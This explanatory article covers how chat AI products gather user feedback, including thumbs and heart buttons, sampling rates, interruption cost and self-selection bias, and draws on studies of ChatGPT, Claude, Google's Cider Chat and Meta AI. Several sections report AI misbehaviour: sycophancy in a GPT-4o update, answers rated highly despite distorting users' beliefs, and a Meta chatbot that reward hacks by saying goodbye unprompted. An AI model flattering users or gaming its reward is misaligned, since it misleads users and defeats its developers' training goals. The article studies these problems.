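# How chat products ask users for feedback: prompt frequency, sampling and the cost of interruption

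## Ways of asking chat users for feedback, and what asking costs

In a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, people write messages and an AI model answers them. The companies that run these products want to know which answers users found good. They learn this from buttons under each answer, questions that appear on the screen, and what users do next for their own reasons. Feedback is usually about a turn, meaning one user message and the assistant's answer to it, though some products ask about a whole session instead.

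Passive controls are buttons, usually thumbs up and thumbs down, that are always on the screen for users to click or ignore. A solicited prompt is a question that appears at a moment the company chooses, such as "How is Claude doing this session?" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A comparison prompt is a solicited prompt that shows two answers to the same message and asks which is better. Behavioural signals are actions that users take for their own purposes and that the company later interprets as feedback. For example, a user may click "regenerate" to get a better cover letter, and the company may count the click against the first draft. That interpretation can be wrong, since some people regenerate only to see a second version.

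Products mix these methods. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's interface in May 2023. The interface had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking either one opened a text box. When a user regenerated an answer, ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same, so a behavioural signal triggered a solicited prompt. By May 2024 ChatGPT was also showing some users two answers side by side.

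Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had given feedback after regenerating and 29% had written comments. These figures are a poor guide to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback. More usefully, the survey found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs, and that the most common reason for having used none of the three methods was not knowing the option existed (about a third of 78 people).

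### What companies do with the answers

Companies use feedback to monitor quality, to compare versions of a model and to train the next one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes all three uses in its account of a failed ChatGPT update. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. After the launch in April 2025, staff monitored user feedback and other signals for two days, then began to withdraw the update. OpenAI had also used thumbs data in training, as one of the scores the model was trained to raise. Companies often do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict feedback and then scores the assistant's answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI trained reward models for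 GPT-4 partly on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue.

Monitoring, comparison and training tolerate different faults in feedback. A team that monitors quality can use a skewed sample if the skew stays the same from week to week. A comparison needs the users of both versions to answer in the same way. Training tolerates the least, because whatever the raters happen to like shapes the assistant that everybody uses. Some companies permanently keep a feedback channel out of training. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage*, the Claude Code session question only measures satisfaction, and its answers cannot be used to train models.

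### How much asking, how much answering

The sampling rate is the probability that an eligible turn or session is chosen for a solicited prompt. In Claude Code, it is a setting between 0 and 1. The response rate is the share of people shown a prompt who answer it. Coverage is the share of all turns or conversations that receive any feedback. If a single prompt is the only source of feedback and every turn is eligible, coverage is the sampling rate times the response rate. For example, if a company showed a prompt on 1% of turns and 20% of people answered, coverage would be 0.2% of turns. Doubling either rate would double coverage, but doubling the sampling rate would also double the number of interruptions.

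A cool-off period is the minimum time before the same user may be asked again. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) explains that Google selects a random set of users each week for its in-product satisfaction surveys, then does not ask them again for 12 weeks. This limits invitations to about one user in twelve, or 8%, in any week. Google samples users rather than page views because sampling page views would favour people who visit many times a week. The teams often aim for 400 or 1,000 completed surveys, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points.

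Those margins cover only random sampling error. Even when invitations are sent at random, the answers are not a random sample, because people choose whether to respond. If respondents differ from non-respondents, the result has non-response bias, which a larger sample of the same kind does not reduce.

### Why the share of thumbs up is hard to read

Passive controls are especially prone to this problem. Bertram, Hollender and colleagues (2025), in *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, a guide written mostly by staff of the software company SAP, warn that feedback buttons draw very pleased and very displeased users more than indifferent ones. They add that no channel they know of delivers a representative sample. Their warning rests on practitioners' judgement, not an experiment, but simple arithmetic shows how much such self-selection can skew the results.

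Let s be the share of turns that satisfy the user, u the chance that a user rates a satisfying turn, and d the chance that a user rates a dissatisfying one. Suppose also that everyone who rates does so honestly, with a thumbs up for satisfaction and a thumbs down for the opposite. Then

positive share of ratings = s·u / (s·u + (1 − s)·d)

In an invented example, 85% of turns satisfy users, who rate 0.4% of those turns and 2% of the turns that disappoint them. Out of 100,000 turns, the company receives 340 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down, so about 53% of ratings are positive. If satisfaction stays at 85% but users rate 0.6% of the good turns and 0.4% of the bad ones, the company receives 510 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, and about 89% of ratings are positive. A manager who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the second product was far better. The manager couldn't detect the error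 from coverage, the share of turns rated, because it is similar in both cases (0.64% and 0.57%).

The odds that a rating is positive equal s/(1 − s) multiplied by u/d. With 85% satisfaction, s/(1 − s) is about 5.7. The ratio u/d is 0.2 in the first example and 1.5 in the second, and you can't tell from the ratings alone which value applies. If users were equally likely to rate good and bad turns, u/d would be 1 and the positive share would equal satisfaction.

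A trend in the positive share can still reflect a change in satisfaction if u/d holds steady. At a ratio of 0.2, a rise in satisfaction from 85% to 90% lifts the positive share from 53% to 64%. But a redesign that makes the thumbs-down button easier to find would lower the share even if the answers stayed the same. The same formula applies when the product prompts users for feedback, with u and d as the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. A prompt helps more the closer it brings those two rates together.

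### What an interruption takes from the user

The obvious way to fix a small, skewed sample is to ask more people, more often, but interruption cost limits how much a product can ask. This cost consists of the time a user takes to answer, the time they take to get back to their task, and annoyance that makes them less willing to answer later or to keep using the product.

Some questions take longer to answer than others. A one-click question takes a moment, while the surveys that companies can run among their own staff inside Claude take about 90 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*. A comparison prompt may need only one click, but answering it honestly requires reading two replies. Counting prompts therefore misses part of the burden. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure this burden for AI agents that ask clarifying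 questions in the middle of a task. Their scheme assigns each question one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. Human judges then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the scheme 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

Psychologists use the term resumption lag for the time between the last response in an interrupting task and the first response back in the original one. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* sums up a large literature in which interrupted tasks take longer and contain more errors, and people sometimes forget to return to them. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people carrying out a memorised procedure averaged 0.225 sequence errors after long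 interruptions and 0.064 after short ones. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* reports more sequence errors in interrupted tasks than in uninterrupted ones at every frequency tested, but the errors in interrupted tasks fell as interruptions became more common, perhaps because people got practice at resuming.

It is unclear how far these results apply to chat. The laboratory tasks had fixed steps that were easy to lose track of, and the interruptions were themselves tasks. A one-click question that appears after an answer is complete probably disrupts users much less, though it may be more disruptive for a programmer who is partway through working out a bug.

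Bertram and colleagues warn that automatic requests may also distort the ratings, because people who are angry about being asked may give low scores. Randomised experiments in the browser extension HabitLab and on LinkedIn provide some evidence on how the frequency of requests affects people later.

### When a question is worth asking

A product should ask only when the expected value of the answer outweighs the expected disruption to the user at that moment. The rule comes from Eric Horvitz's work at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued that software should act on its own initiative only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing, and that it should consider waiting for a less distracting moment. His test case was LookOut, a program that read e-mail and offered to put meetings in the calendar.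 It estimated the probability that the user wanted this and, depending on the estimate, did nothing, asked, or went ahead.

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper from the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel calculated when an e-mail alert is worth the interruption. A computer can use the calendar, typing and sound in the room to estimate the probability that its user is in each state of attention. The expected cost of an alert is the sum of the cost in each state multiplied by the probability of that state. If an interruption costs a busy person $2 and an idle one $1, and the user is busy with probability 0.7, the expected cost is $1.70. The value of the alert is what the user gains by learning of the message now rather than the next time they check the inbox. The system sends the alert when its value exceeds its expected cost.

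A question's value depends on what its answer might change. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that can ask about an unclear request. The agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, weights these estimates by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks only if the difference is larger than a fixed cost per question. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. However, the researchers chose the cost themselves, and nobody knows what it is in a live product.

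By the same reasoning, a rating is useless if the company would do the same thing whatever the user clicked, and each additional rating is less useful than the last. At Google's survey sizes, increasing the number of responses from 400 to 1,000 improves precision by only two points.

*Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) tested the rule with real users. A program called BusyBody asked people at their office computers whether they were busy and used their answers to learn to predict when they would be. The researchers randomly assigned Microsoft employees to one of four policies for two weeks and had usable data from 37. The first policy asked at random times, and the second asked when the model's prediction was uncertain. The third asked when the expected improvement in the model outweighed the cost of disruption. The fourth did the same, but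 could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and bring them back when they did.

| Policy | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random times | 21.35 | 73% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When the model was unsure | 19.73 | 64% | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| Value against cost | 16.17 | 63% | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| Value against cost, with old answers managed | 4.65 | 47% | 69.8% | 4.9 |

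The last policy asked less than a quarter as many questions as random timing and learned about as much. The plain rule spared users far fewer questions, and its count was not reliably different from that of random timing. Most of the reduction seems to have come from making better use of answers already collected. The difference in annoyance only just reached statistical significance in a small group, though every participant also received two random test questions an hour, which probably narrowed it. Of the 36 people who completed the final survey, 24 wanted the questions confined to a short training period.

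Few chat products could estimate all this for every turn, so designers use cruder methods. A cool-off period limits how often any one person is asked. Timing can make each question less disruptive. Anthropic shows its organisation surveys only at a natural break, such as after a reply, and never during a running task. Müller and Sedley describe Google's surveys as avoiding pop-ups that block the page until the user responds. A cap on the number of questions is cruder still, but in tests with simulated users, Zhang and colleagues found that limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut their measure of user burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward.

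Ratings differ from alerts and clarifying questions in who benefits. An e-mail alert interrupts and helps the same person, and a clarifying question improves the answer the user is waiting for. A rating takes the user's time but usually does nothing for the turn it concerns, and the benefit goes to the company and its later users. The rule still applies if the company counts the user's loss in full. A company that counts only what its logs record will notice ignored prompts and inactive accounts but overlook the time that prompts take from users.

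## Thumbs buttons in Google's coding assistant and in Claude

A thumbs button doesn't interrupt anyone, but most people never click it. One of the few public counts of these clicks comes from Cider Chat, the AI assistant in the code editor Google's engineers use. Engineers ask it to explain errors, answer questions about code or suggest solutions, and can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of its logs, from 10 March to 11 May 2025.

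More than 10,000 people used Cider Chat in that time. The researchers excluded everyone with ten requests or fewer, a threshold they based on median use, and picked 372 of the remaining users at random. These users had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns, an average of 17 conversations and 97 turns each. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%).

If each conversation belongs to one person, at most about 120 of the 372 users rated anything, so at least two-thirds of these fairly regular users never clicked a thumbs button in the nine weeks. Those who did often clicked more than once in the same conversation, which would rarely happen if the ratings were spread evenly over 36,000 turns. A few users may therefore account for much of the data. This makes the 0.6% less precise than you would expect from the sample size. With 372 users, the margin of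 error for shares of users is 5 points, but a handful of people could noticeably change a count of 200 clicks. Leaving out the light users probably mattered less, because people with ten requests or fewer add little to the total turns.

Nam and colleagues attribute the low coverage to a lack of motivation to interrupt work, which is plausible, but they didn't ask the engineers. Coverage can be far higher when somebody asks for feedback. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tool for clinical genomics in which researchers asked participants to submit feedback on each analysis they completed. The 11 participants had 111 conversations and submitted feedback 96 times (86%). Even the least responsive participant submitted feedback two times for every three conversations. People who agree to join a trial are more cooperative than ordinary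 users, so the request explains only part of the gap between 86% and 2%.

### Reading the next message instead

Nam and colleagues built a classifier that uses an engineer's next message as a behavioural signal about the previous answer, rather than asking for more ratings. For example, an engineer who replies "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" has given Google feedback on that answer without clicking a thumbs button.

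The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to sort each message into one of five classes, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as negative. So whenever it classified a message as negative, they used a second set of instructions to separate the engineer's own words from the error log, then classified only the engineer's words. They converted the classes to scores from −1 to 1 and averaged them to rate each conversation.

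The classifier could score 83% of turns and 67% of conversations, but those percentages overstate its usefulness because most of the scores were neutral. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Together, that is still more than 13 times the coverage of the thumbs buttons. Only about 70 turns were extremely negative and 10 extremely positive.

Complaints outnumbered compliments by seven to one, but this doesn't show that engineers disliked the assistant, because users have to write back to get a wrong answer corrected and can get on with their work after a right one. In the positive-share formula, a dissatisfied user's chance of leaving a signal is therefore much higher than a satisfied user's.

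In one of two checks on the classifier, the researchers compared its results with users' thumbs ratings. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a next message that the classifier labeled positive or negative. On those turns the two measures agreed more often than chance would explain (p < 0.01), with a correlation that works out at about 0.5. Users had rated about 200 turns in total, so after roughly five out of six rated turns, the next message was neutral or there wasn't one.

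Two of the researchers also labelled 50 random messages from each category by hand. They agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Their final labels matched the classifier's for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones, or 75% overall. If the neutral figure holds for all the logs, the classifier overlooked an opinion in about 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found one. This may be partly because the labellers read the surrounding conversation and counted a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction, even when the engineer used no emotional words.

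A larger limitation is that the method never scores the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. That answer may have solved the problem or made the engineer give up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Nam and colleagues also skip the first message, since there is no earlier answer for it to react to, so the third of conversations with only one turn received no score. A thumbs button can cover these cases if the user clicks it.

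The researchers also tested whether sentiment predicted continued use of the product. Engineers with more negative scores in the first four weeks of the comparison were slightly less likely to return in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, so sentiment explained about 2% of the variation. Nam and colleagues recommend the score as a filter for finding conversations worth reading, not as a measure of overall satisfaction. It seems well suited to that use, especially for finding complaints.

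GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback* sets out a plan to calculate a single sentiment score for its Duo chat assistant from thumbs and other data, such as response times, the tools the assistant used, and the first and last actions in a chat. The score would cover more conversations than thumbs alone, but GitLab would have to check it against something other than the thumbs that go into it.

### Half a million ratings of Claude

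Anthropic has published far more thumbs data for Claude, though not the coverage. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether conversations with Claude could distort people's beliefs, values or decisions, and whether this was becoming more common. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers used the rated ones to look back over a year.

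The researchers sampled 563,612 rated Claude conversations. Each full month from October 2024 to October 2025 contributed about 42,857, and the first part of November 2025 added 6,475. The monthly numbers are equal because of the sampling. The researchers apparently aimed to split 600,000 conversations evenly across 14 months, which gives 42,857 a month. The monthly totals therefore don't show how often Claude's users click the thumbs buttons, only that they produced at least that many ratings a month.

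Thumbs up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024, 72.8% in December, 80.8% in March 2025, and 83.7% in both July and October. The share over the whole period was 79.8%. The odds that a rating was positive nearly doubled between December 2024 and October 2025, from 2.7 to 5.1. The cause could be better answers or a change in who clicks.

Software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, while personal subjects such as relationships and mental health made up a growing one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people may click to report basic failures, which would increase the share of other kinds of conversation in the sample. They warn that raters select themselves and may be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or bad, so they advise against comparing rates in the thumbs data with rates in general traffic. They consider the trends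 informative, but accept that changes in who gives feedback could have caused some of them.

### When people approve of a harmful answer

Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for three kinds of risk in the rated conversations. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, as when Claude confirms a person's unfounded suspicion that the government is following them. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. Action distortion potential means that the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a love interest messages that Claude wrote. The researchers use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person really values or what they did afterwards.

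For all three kinds, people gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to rated conversations in general. The researchers found the same pattern within every subject area, so it wasn't simply that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

The ratings were different when the transcript contained signs that harm had already happened. When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments in ways that seemed at odds with their own values, the share of thumbs up was well below average. But the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The result for moral judgments may also rest on very few cases, since the researchers found none in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary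 conversations. When users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs up was above average. These users didn't know the belief was false and may have been grateful for it.

A thumb therefore records whether the user was pleased when they clicked, not whether the answer helped them. The two can differ even when a mistake is harmless, since an engineer may be pleased with code that contains a bug they haven't found yet. Nam and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their sentiment scores. The difference matters most when a company trains its models on thumbs, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes.

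The Claude result has weaknesses. The researchers assessed the whole conversation up to the rated message, but a user may have been rating one useful paragraph in an otherwise worrying exchange. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but one level separates a "mild" conversation from a "moderate" one, which was flagged.

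Timing could also explain part of the gap. Flagged conversations became more common during 2025, especially after May, and ratings of all conversations were also higher by then. Sharma and colleagues compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, not with others from the same month. Even if every flagged conversation had come from the month with the highest ratings, timing would account for only about four percentage points of the gap.

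The researchers then tested whether a preference model, a kind of reward model, also favored disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best ones. Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common, so the model didn't reproduce the raters' apparent preference for them or counteract it.

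### Why people leave the buttons alone

Users rarely benefit from clicking a thumbs button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and eBay, examined 32 AI products and features that ask for feedback. The forms often mentioned no benefit to the user, or promised only that feedback would help improve the model, which mainly benefits the company. When the researchers tested their own design with 13 eBay users, some doubted that anyone would read their feedback.

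Experience with ChatGPT gives people some reason to doubt that their feedback will get a response. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, 11% said they had heard anything back. An engineer who types a correction to a bad answer from Cider Chat may get a better one within seconds, while a thumbs down doesn't change the answer. That may be why complaints in messages were so much more common than ratings.

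Frik and colleagues found that thumbs buttons were harder to notice when users had to hover over an answer, press and hold it, or open a menu to see them. When the thumbs sat directly below the answer, all the test users noticed them, though some didn't fully understand what they were for. Users also disagreed about whether they were rating the latest answer or the whole feature. Some who had to report a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, passed over the thumbs and looked for a separate way to report it. A company that relies on thumbs may therefore miss some serious problems.

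Some products asked for both good and bad feedback on the web but only bad feedback on a phone, so their share of positive ratings would depend partly on which device people used.

Misclicks add errors and may put some people off rating. In May 2023, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT users couldn't change a rating after submitting it. Users complain about this in several threads on OpenAI's community forum. In *Feature Request*, one user had just hit the wrong thumb for about the fifth time and guessed that at least 5% of their ratings were wrong. The user who started *Suggestion for Improving Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback System* found the buttons too close together. Another user in that thread had discovered that refreshing the page brought the buttons back, and later posters objected that OpenAI had merged the two thumbs into one menu, so that a rating took two clicks. In *User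 Feedback for OpenAI*, a user couldn't tell whether the app had registered a tap, or which thumb they had hit. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, and don't show how common misclicks are or whether they stop people from rating.

Still, when most ratings are positive, a few misclicks can make up a noticeable share of the negative ones. Suppose people intend 80 out of 100 ratings as thumbs up and 20 as thumbs down, and hit the wrong button 5% of the time. Four of the intended thumbs up become thumbs down, and one intended thumbs down becomes a thumbs up. The company receives 77 thumbs up, close to the intended 80, but about one in six of its 23 thumbs down is a mistake. An undo button would matter most to staff who read the negative ratings to find out what went wrong. The design that Frik and colleagues tested has a thank-you message with a link to undo the feedback.

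### When a thumb releases the whole conversation

Rating an answer can also reduce some users' privacy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who use ChatGPT as individuals can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Someone who discusses a medical problem over 30 messages and gives the last answer a thumbs up may let OpenAI train on all 30. In OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers try out its models, organisations can turn on a thumbs-down button that lets users share the conversation so far, including any files they have uploaded.

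Users who know about the ChatGPT term have a good reason not to click, and those who opted out of training have already shown that they care. Suppose, as an invented example, that these users account for 20% of turns and rate 0.1% of them, while everyone else rates 0.6%. They would supply only 4% of the ratings, so OpenAI would learn very little about what they need. If 75% of their turns were satisfactory, compared with 85% for everyone else, and people rated good and bad turns equally often, the ratings would overstate overall satisfaction by less than two points.

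The term may also discourage people who haven't opted out from rating their most private conversations. Solanasis' *AI Training Opt-Out Guide* tells readers not to use thumbs on sensitive chats. If many people did this, conversations about health, legal trouble or confidential work would be underrepresented among rated chats. Whole workplaces can also be missing from the sample, because an organisation's owners can turn off thumbs for all its members, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. Organisations that handle confidential material seem the most likely to do so.

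A term can only put off people who know about it. Frik and colleagues found that some products' mobile versions had no privacy notice, or had one whose information differed from the web notice. Some people may therefore rate without realising what they are sharing, which would keep the sample broader but without their informed consent.

No published study appears to have measured how data terms change who clicks a thumbs button. The nearest evidence is a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), in which 205 people used a chatbot and then decided whether to donate their conversations to open-source AI development; 91.7% donated. Neither a label explaining the data use nor a dashboard for setting conditions changed that rate, though people who had the dashboard used it to limit how their data could be used and for how long.

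The result suggests that many people will share chatbot conversations when they see a public benefit and little risk. It is weak evidence about ChatGPT users who have already refused to let OpenAI train on theirs. OpenAI could compare how often those users and others click the thumbs buttons, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. A better test would show the term before the click to a random half of users and check whether they rate less often than the rest.

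## Heart reactions at Meta and thumbs at OpenAI as training signals

When a company trains on feedback, the few users who click influence the answers that everyone gets. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions. A user leaves a heart by pressing and holding a reply, then choosing the emoji. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get one, while Google's engineers rated six times that share of turns with thumbs.

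Reward models usually learn from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues wanted to train one on user feedback instead, because annotators may not share users' priorities.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI also collected thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test for that link, they ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor. The outcome was whether a new user was active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. They controlled for several factors, including how many prompts the person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

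Users whose first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). For the same difference in thumbs-up ratio, the odds were 5% higher (1.05), and for thumbs-down ratio they were 7% lower (0.93).

These differences are small. If 30% of new users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. The regression also can't show that better replies caused both the hearts and the return visits, since people who enjoy chatting with a bot may leave more hearts and come back anyway. Hearts predicted retention only slightly better than thumbs up, and the researchers give no margins of error for the comparison. Thumbs down predicted retention about as strongly as hearts, but in the opposite direction.

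Han and colleagues also chose the heart because users tended to give it to encouraging, positive replies. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. This makes the heart a narrow measure, since someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula may be just as satisfied but feel no urge to send one.

### Upsampling a rare reaction

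Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, Meta AI's reply and a label. The label was 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A random million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore upsampled the hearts, deliberately over-representing them so that 10% of their million examples had one. They used this data to train a reward model called P[Love] from a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model.

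Upsampling changes what the scores mean. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. To get back to real traffic, you divide the odds by 111:

true odds of a heart = score / (1 − score) / 111

A score of 50% means even odds of a heart on the rebalanced data, but the true odds are 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%. A score of 10% corresponds to the average heart rate of 0.1%, and a score of 90% to only a 7.5% chance of a heart. These figures assume that the scores are accurate on the rebalanced data and that Meta picked the examples within each group at random.

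The conversion never changes the order of two scores, so upsampling does no harm when a company only wants to know which of two replies is more likely to get a heart. But upsampling would badly mislead anyone who read the score as the actual probability of a heart. P[Love] ranked replies well on 5,000 later conversations, where it would score a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

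### Why silence is not dislike

In Han and colleagues' data, a 0 means only that nobody left a heart, though they define it as negative feedback. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 replies satisfy users and only one reply, from among those 800, gets a heart. Then 799 of the 999 replies labelled 0 satisfied users, which is almost the same proportion as among all 1,000.

The labels are still somewhat informative, because P[Love] can be trained on them to predict which kinds of reply get more hearts. But a heart rate, like the share of thumbs up, also depends on how often satisfied users click. If recipes and farewells satisfy people equally often, but satisfied users are four times as likely to put a heart on a farewell, farewells get the higher score. When users have never discovered the long press, every reply they receive is labeled zero, even if they like it.

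A reply's position in the conversation can also affect whether it gets a heart. A user may enjoy ten replies in a row and put a heart only on the last one. The first nine then count as failures if they are in the training data.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same message, but hearts come from separate conversations. To test whether this matters, the researchers took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if a rater had accepted it or 0 if the rater had rejected it. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs. This is encouraging for training on separate conversations, but the test doesn't cover users who don't react, because a rater had read and rejected every answer labelled 0.

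P[Love] also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. The researchers tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

### Predicting hearts, then training for them

Meta first tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. It took ten versions of the chatbot that it hadn't trained directly for hearts, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and calculated each version's average score. It then compared these averages with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when it had tried the versions on real users. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard calculation still gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

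A company that wants to interrupt people less can use this result to reject a version that is likely to earn fewer hearts before any user sees it, without asking anyone a question. But the company still learns only about hearts. Han and colleagues found P[Love] poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

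Meta then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to P[Love]. All three versions gave a helpfulness reward model a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model a weight of 0.3. During training, each model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

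| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart rate against baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The researchers calculated that the true increase was between 19% and 37% for the aggressive version and between 1% and 19% for the moderate one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while some users may leave many hearts and most leave none. The aggressive version's increase is probably too large for this to matter, but the moderate version's could be due to chance.

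Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. In this type of model, however, the gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that annotators would prefer one answer to the other. If Meta reported raw scores, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions, so tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase them further.

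### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Training the chatbot to get more heart reactions mostly changed its tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also began ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user said hello partway through a conversation and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and said it again each time the user typed more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

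Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users probably left those hearts because they had got what they wanted and were leaving, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. But a chatbot can say goodbye at any time, and P[Love] would often reward it for doing so. Choosing among four replies to the same prompt cancels out differences between users and topics, but it can't correct this error, because the goodbye is part of the reply.

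Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but "bye" had become nearly three times as common even in the moderate one. That word is unusually easy to count, whereas unwarranted reassurance would be much harder to find, and a user might well reward it with a heart. The researchers limited the problem by keeping the weight on hearts low, and suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. The live test measured heart rates, not whether more people came back, so it didn't check the link with retention, a main reason for choosing hearts.

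A later Meta project made less use of such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In the end it kept only the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation, and used them to select replies for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because the user data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers.

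Continued conversation, as a training signal, has roughly the opposite bias to hearts. It favours replies that keep people talking, whether or not they need to, and counts against a natural goodbye. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours separately, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. In Meta's case, if a chatbot gained hearts by cutting conversations short, the prediction for hearts would rise while the prediction for continued conversation fell.

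### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

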